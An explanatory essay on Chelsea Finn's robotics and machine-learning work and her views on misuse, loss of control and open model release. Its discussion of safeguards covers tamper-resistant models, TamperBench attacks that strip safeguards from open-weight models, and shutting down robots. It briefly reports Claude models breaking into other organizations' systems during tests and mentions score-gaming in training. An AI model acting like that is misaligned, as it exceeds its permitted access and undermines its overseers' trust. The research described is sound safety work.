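Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, tested an early version of the idea, with Finn as a co-author. Their program shows a user two groups of pictures from one category, those that the classifier got right and those that it got wrong. The user looks for a difference and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." A second network, CLIP, scores how well each picture matches the user's words, and the program uses the scores to divide the category's training pictures into two sets, D₁ and D₂. It then retrains the last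 layer of the classifier to reduce

max(L(D₁), L(D₂))

where L is the average error on a set. Only the larger of the two errors counts, so the classifier can't make up for bad results on birds away from trees with excellent results on birds in front of them.

The researchers recruited 26 people without expertise in machine learning, who spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two sets of pictures. One set showed land birds and water birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. After ordinary training, the classifier was right 96% of the time overall, but only 63.4% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. With the participants' descriptions, accuracy on the worst combination rose to 69.8% on average and to 82.5% for the best participant. Overall accuracy fell to 84.1% on average, a large loss for a gain of about six points on the worst combination.

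In the second set, the classifier had to sort portraits of celebrities by whether the person was blond. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 31.1% to 83.7%, and overall accuracy fell by only about two points. Users' descriptions account for only part of the improvement, because balancing the numbers of blond and non-blond examples achieved 65.8% on the worst group without their help. The averages for both sets also use each participant's most successful phrase. Still, the best participants did about as well as a method that requires someone to label the misleading feature in every training picture.

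Lee and colleagues then used the program themselves on ImageNet, a large, widely studied collection of photographs, and found 31 misleading patterns. For instance, the classifier recognized sliding doors in buildings but missed every one on a car. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. The program was evidently better at finding errors than at fixing them, since the classifier still got more than 70% of the difficult pictures wrong.

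Murty, Manning and colleagues had already corrected language models in a similar way in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022), using short written rules such as "if a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative". One to seven of these rules improved accuracy by about one to four points on parts of a set of reviews, and matching their effect could take as many as 100 labelled examples.

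Finn's group has since extended verbal feedback to robots. *Lessons from Chelsea Finn* describes "Yell At Your Robot", in which a person calls out corrections during a long task and the robot carries them out using its existing skills. In "Freeform Preference Learning", people describe in their own words how they want a task done, including how fast and how hygienically. This gives the robot more to learn from than Recap's marks for success and failure. A robot that wipes the table quickly with a dirty cloth might be marked successful, but a person can approve of its speed and still object to the dirty cloth. The digest also lists research by Finn and others on how training a system to maximize a score can raise the score while the real quality of its work stalls or declines.

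Verbal corrections work better for some mistakes than others. "Use a clean cloth" names an object and a choice, which a model trained on text and pictures can connect with what the robot sees. It is much harder to describe how firmly to grip a wet glass. An expert can correct mistakes like that by taking over the robot's arms and showing it what to do.

### Her objection to treating robots as human

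Finn objects to treating robots as if they were human because one impressive demonstration misleads viewers about what else the robot can do. Viewers can safely assume that a person who makes good espresso can also pour a glass of water, but they can't assume this of a robot. Finn told Schmidt Sciences that robots "make mistakes that a human would never make" and can do something that looks very complex but fail at something basic. Amin and colleagues trained a separate specialist version of their model for each task, so a video of a robot making espresso for 13 hours is no evidence that the same policy can assemble a box.

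Her comparison of a corrected model to a student has the same weakness, and she described some of the differences herself. A student can explain the lesson back to the teacher, but that conversation is much harder with a model. The model also has to connect the word "trees" with the right parts of the picture, and even if it stops relying on trees, it may pick up another misleading pattern. Finn said her group had not yet built a process in which the teacher repeatedly checks and corrects the model.

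## What has she said about misuse and loss of control?

Finn has said far less in public about the dangers of capable AI than about how to make robots work. Her fullest known answer is a short exchange in *Teaching Robots How to Do Everything*, the 5 June 2025 episode of the podcast What's Your Problem? Her replies about misuse and robots taking over come to about 160 words. The published transcript garbles a few of them, but the meaning is clear.

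### The June 2025 exchange

The host, Jacob Goldstein, asked what might stop the company from succeeding, and Finn talked about unsolved research problems. He then asked what would worry her if the work went well. She replied that she shouldn't be too worried, but that people easily underestimate how hard it is to deploy a new technology. She said that the world is not yet ready for something that doesn't exist, and that there are many unknowns.

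Goldstein said that the people who know most about language models seem to be the most worried about them. He thought this was unusual in the history of technology, except perhaps for the atomic bomb. He asked Finn whether she shared their worries and whether she was concerned about bad actors using a foundation model for robots.

Finn accepted that plenty of technology can be used to help or to harm. She attributed many of the fears about language models to the greater autonomy people are giving them. But she works with robots herself, and she told Goldstein, "I don't see a world in which they will be taking over." She said that throwing some water on one of the company's current robots would stop it.

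Goldstein was sure the company could solve that problem. Finn said it already had a newer version that was much more waterproof. Later in the episode, she said the team wanted the waterproofing so that a robot could practise pouring liquids as part of making a bowl of cereal. Goldstein also asked whether she was unconcerned because people could just turn a robot off. Finn agreed, and added that there would always be dual-use concerns but that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

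### Could people always stop a robot?

Finn's example fits the robots she had in 2025, which couldn't stop anyone from unplugging them. They still failed at some chores in new homes and sometimes got stuck trying to pick up a cutting board.

A better argument for her side, which she did not make on the podcast, is that robots can't spread the way software does. Anyone can copy a program in seconds, but a factory has to build each new robot, and people have to deliver, charge and repair it, even if it is waterproof.

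Her company, Physical Intelligence, hopes for many more robots, though, and sturdier ones. In February 2026 it predicted that easy access to models like its own would bring robots into homes, hospitals, offices, warehouses and factories. In October, the company showed a customer's wheel loader filling a dump truck in Utah with nobody inside the loader. A wheel loader can work in the rain, and it could injure someone before anyone reached a switch.

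Somebody also has to notice that a robot needs stopping, which is easy in a lab full of researchers. But there may be nobody watching a thousand robots that work at night in different buildings, and if they all run the same model, the same fault could appear in many of them at once. Most robots used by the company's customers depend on a model that runs on remote computers, so the company could presumably cut them all off together. It can't do that to a robot that runs a downloaded model on its own computer.

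Finn traced the fears about language models to autonomy, but her company is trying to make robots more autonomous. The October announcement gives "end-to-end autonomy" as a goal. If autonomy is a good reason to worry about language models, it will become a better reason to worry about robots as the robots improve.

Finn also co-wrote *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long Stanford report, with many others. Its robotics section discusses robots that behave unexpectedly or fail to generalize in new situations, and proposes, among other things, developing formal safety guarantees. For example, engineers can calculate a "safe set", the positions and speeds from which a robot can still avoid a collision. A separate controller then overrides the policy before the robot leaves that set, so nobody has to stand by to intervene.

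This works best when engineers can define the danger in advance. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that hazards depend on context and that no single mechanism reliably covers them all. Carrying a knife across a kitchen may be safe until a child runs in. Recordings of real robots also contain very few catastrophes, so a policy has few examples to learn from.

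Finn's argument doesn't apply to AI systems that act only through computers. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. But Goldstein's question was partly about robots and Finn's answer was almost entirely about them, so treating her answer as her view of AI in general would be unfair.

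### The benefits she expects

Goldstein asked Finn for the "happy story" and suggested a date ten years away, but she declined to say how many years it would take. She hoped hardware developers would find it fairly easy to teach a machine something useful. When he encouraged her to think bigger, she said robots could help people stay independent as they age, which she called a huge benefit. She said they might also eliminate abusive labour practices in manufacturing and elsewhere by doing the work instead. She expected people to invent other uses that are hard to imagine now.

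She didn't mention that a robot's mistakes are most dangerous around frail people, or that workers replaced by robots would escape the abuse but lose their wages.

She also didn't explain how she weighed the benefits against the harms. She may well be right that the benefits are greater. That is a reason to develop the technology, but it doesn't determine how a company should release it, because a developer can try to prevent some of the harm while keeping most of the benefits.

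### Why the company released its models

In February 2025, Physical Intelligence (2025) published the code and weights of π0, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The company has also given robot designs to hardware makers. Finn had also taken part in open releases as an academic. Her curriculum vitae lists papers on two open-source robot models from 2024, OpenVLA and Octo.

Finn told No Priors that people are sometimes shocked by this openness and ask about intellectual property. Her main reason was that the field is so young. She expected much better models within one to three years, and she wanted the world to be "more ready" for them, with sturdier robots and more people who know how to use them. Openness also helps with hiring, because good researchers want to share their ideas and get credit for them.

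She ended that answer by saying that "the biggest risk with this bet is that it won't work," referring to the project's possible failure rather than any danger to other people if it succeeded.

On *What's Your Problem?*, she compared her company's models with GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI language models. She thought OpenAI would still be in an excellent position if it had released GPT-3 openly. This reasonably answers the worry that openness helps competitors, but it doesn't address misuse, which harms people outside the company.

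Her reasons fit the concern she raised with Goldstein about an unprepared world, because early releases give people time to learn. But she was talking about preparing people to use robots, and people would also need to prepare for others misusing them. The company's February 2025 announcement doesn't mention misuse.

### The case against unrestricted release

Finn co-authored *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which pointed out that foundation models make both harmful and useful systems cheaper to build. For example, a government could adapt a language model to identify dissidents, and an attacker could adapt an object-recognition model to turn commercial drones into weapons. The paper also gave real cases, including one in which somebody trained GPT-J, an open language model, on posts from the forum 4chan, many of them hateful, and then used it to post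 there.

Physical Intelligence found that 1 to 20 hours of recordings were enough to adapt π0 to a variety of tasks. There is no obvious reason a harmful task would need more. In 2025 this probably mattered little, since a policy that often failed at chores would not have been much use to a criminal. The objection becomes stronger as the models improve. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, traces the most pressing safety and security concerns to the models' ability to connect reasoning to physical action, which is also what makes them useful.

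A developer can forbid harmful uses in its licence. Boston Dynamics, a robot maker, prohibits customers from modifying its robots to kill. *pi0-base PyTorch checkpoint*, a third party's converted copy of π0, lists two licences for the model. One is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict how people use the software, and the other is Google's terms of use for its Gemma models. Henderson and colleagues doubted that licences could do much by themselves. A developer has to find out who is breaking the terms, and that person may live in a country that won't enforce them.

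### An attempt to build protection into a model

In 2023, Finn co-authored Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method for training language models on human preferences. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but if its weights are open, anyone can undo the refusals with further training. Henderson and colleagues wanted a model that would remain good at its intended task but, even after further training, give an attacker no advantage over training one from scratch for a harmful task.

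Their method reverses the aim of Finn's 2017 work on meta-learning. The researchers simulate an attacker who trains the model on the harmful task for K steps. They then adjust the starting parameters θ so that this training works badly:

θ ← θ − η∇[G(θ) − (1/K) Σ H(θₖ)]

G is the error on the intended task, H is the error on the harmful task, θₖ stands for the parameters after k of the attacker's steps, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Because of the minus sign before H, each adjustment lowers G and raises H.

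The team tested the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. The intended task was to identify each person's profession, and the "harmful" task was to identify their gender. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" or "their", because otherwise even an untrained network could learn to identify gender from ten examples. They then tried to train the protected model on the harmful task, as an attacker would, using 50 training set-ups for each amount of data. It was hardly better at identifying gender than a network trained from random parameters, and it could still identify professions. An older method, which removes information about gender without simulating an attacker, had no apparent effect.

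The experiment tested one tiny model on one pair of tasks, and the method requires the developer to have examples of the harmful task in advance. Henderson and colleagues warned against overconfidence and expected attackers to find ways around some of the protections.

Later results on larger models are mostly discouraging. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported progress with a related method, but the protection varied with the type of attack. In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight language models, including one that the 2024 method was supposed to protect. Each model was vulnerable to at least one attack. The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help. After the worst attack on it, each model scored above 0.74, and its score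 on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth.

Those tests covered language models. Robot policies pose a further difficulty, because harmful and harmless tasks can require the same movements. A robot could use the same grip to hand a knife to a cook or to threaten someone, so a developer would struggle to block the threat without also blocking the handover.

### What the API changes

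The API that Physical Intelligence opened to developers in October 2026 offers another form of control, because the latest models stay on computers that the company manages. Henderson and colleagues noted that a model developer who provides access this way can cut off a malicious user at any time, but must monitor how people use the service. A robotics company may have an advantage over a chatbot company in this monitoring, because the demonstrations that customers upload show what they want the robot to do.

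The API makes such checks possible, but Physical Intelligence presented it mainly as a convenience for developers and a way to learn from their experience. Dina reported that the launch had also increased investors' interest in the company's next funding round.

This control does not extend to the older models. *pi0.5 base*, another third-party copy, lists versions of both π0 and π0.5 that the company publishes for download. Keeping the older models open while offering the latest ones as a service is compatible with Finn's 2025 argument, which relied on the idea that the released models were early and would soon be overtaken by much better ones.

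A person who loses access to the API could still use π0.5 or look for another developer's model. In September 2026, Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* announced an open-weight model for controlling robots, to be released publicly in the coming months. Henderson and colleagues had noted that access limits work only if every developer of a comparable model agrees to them.
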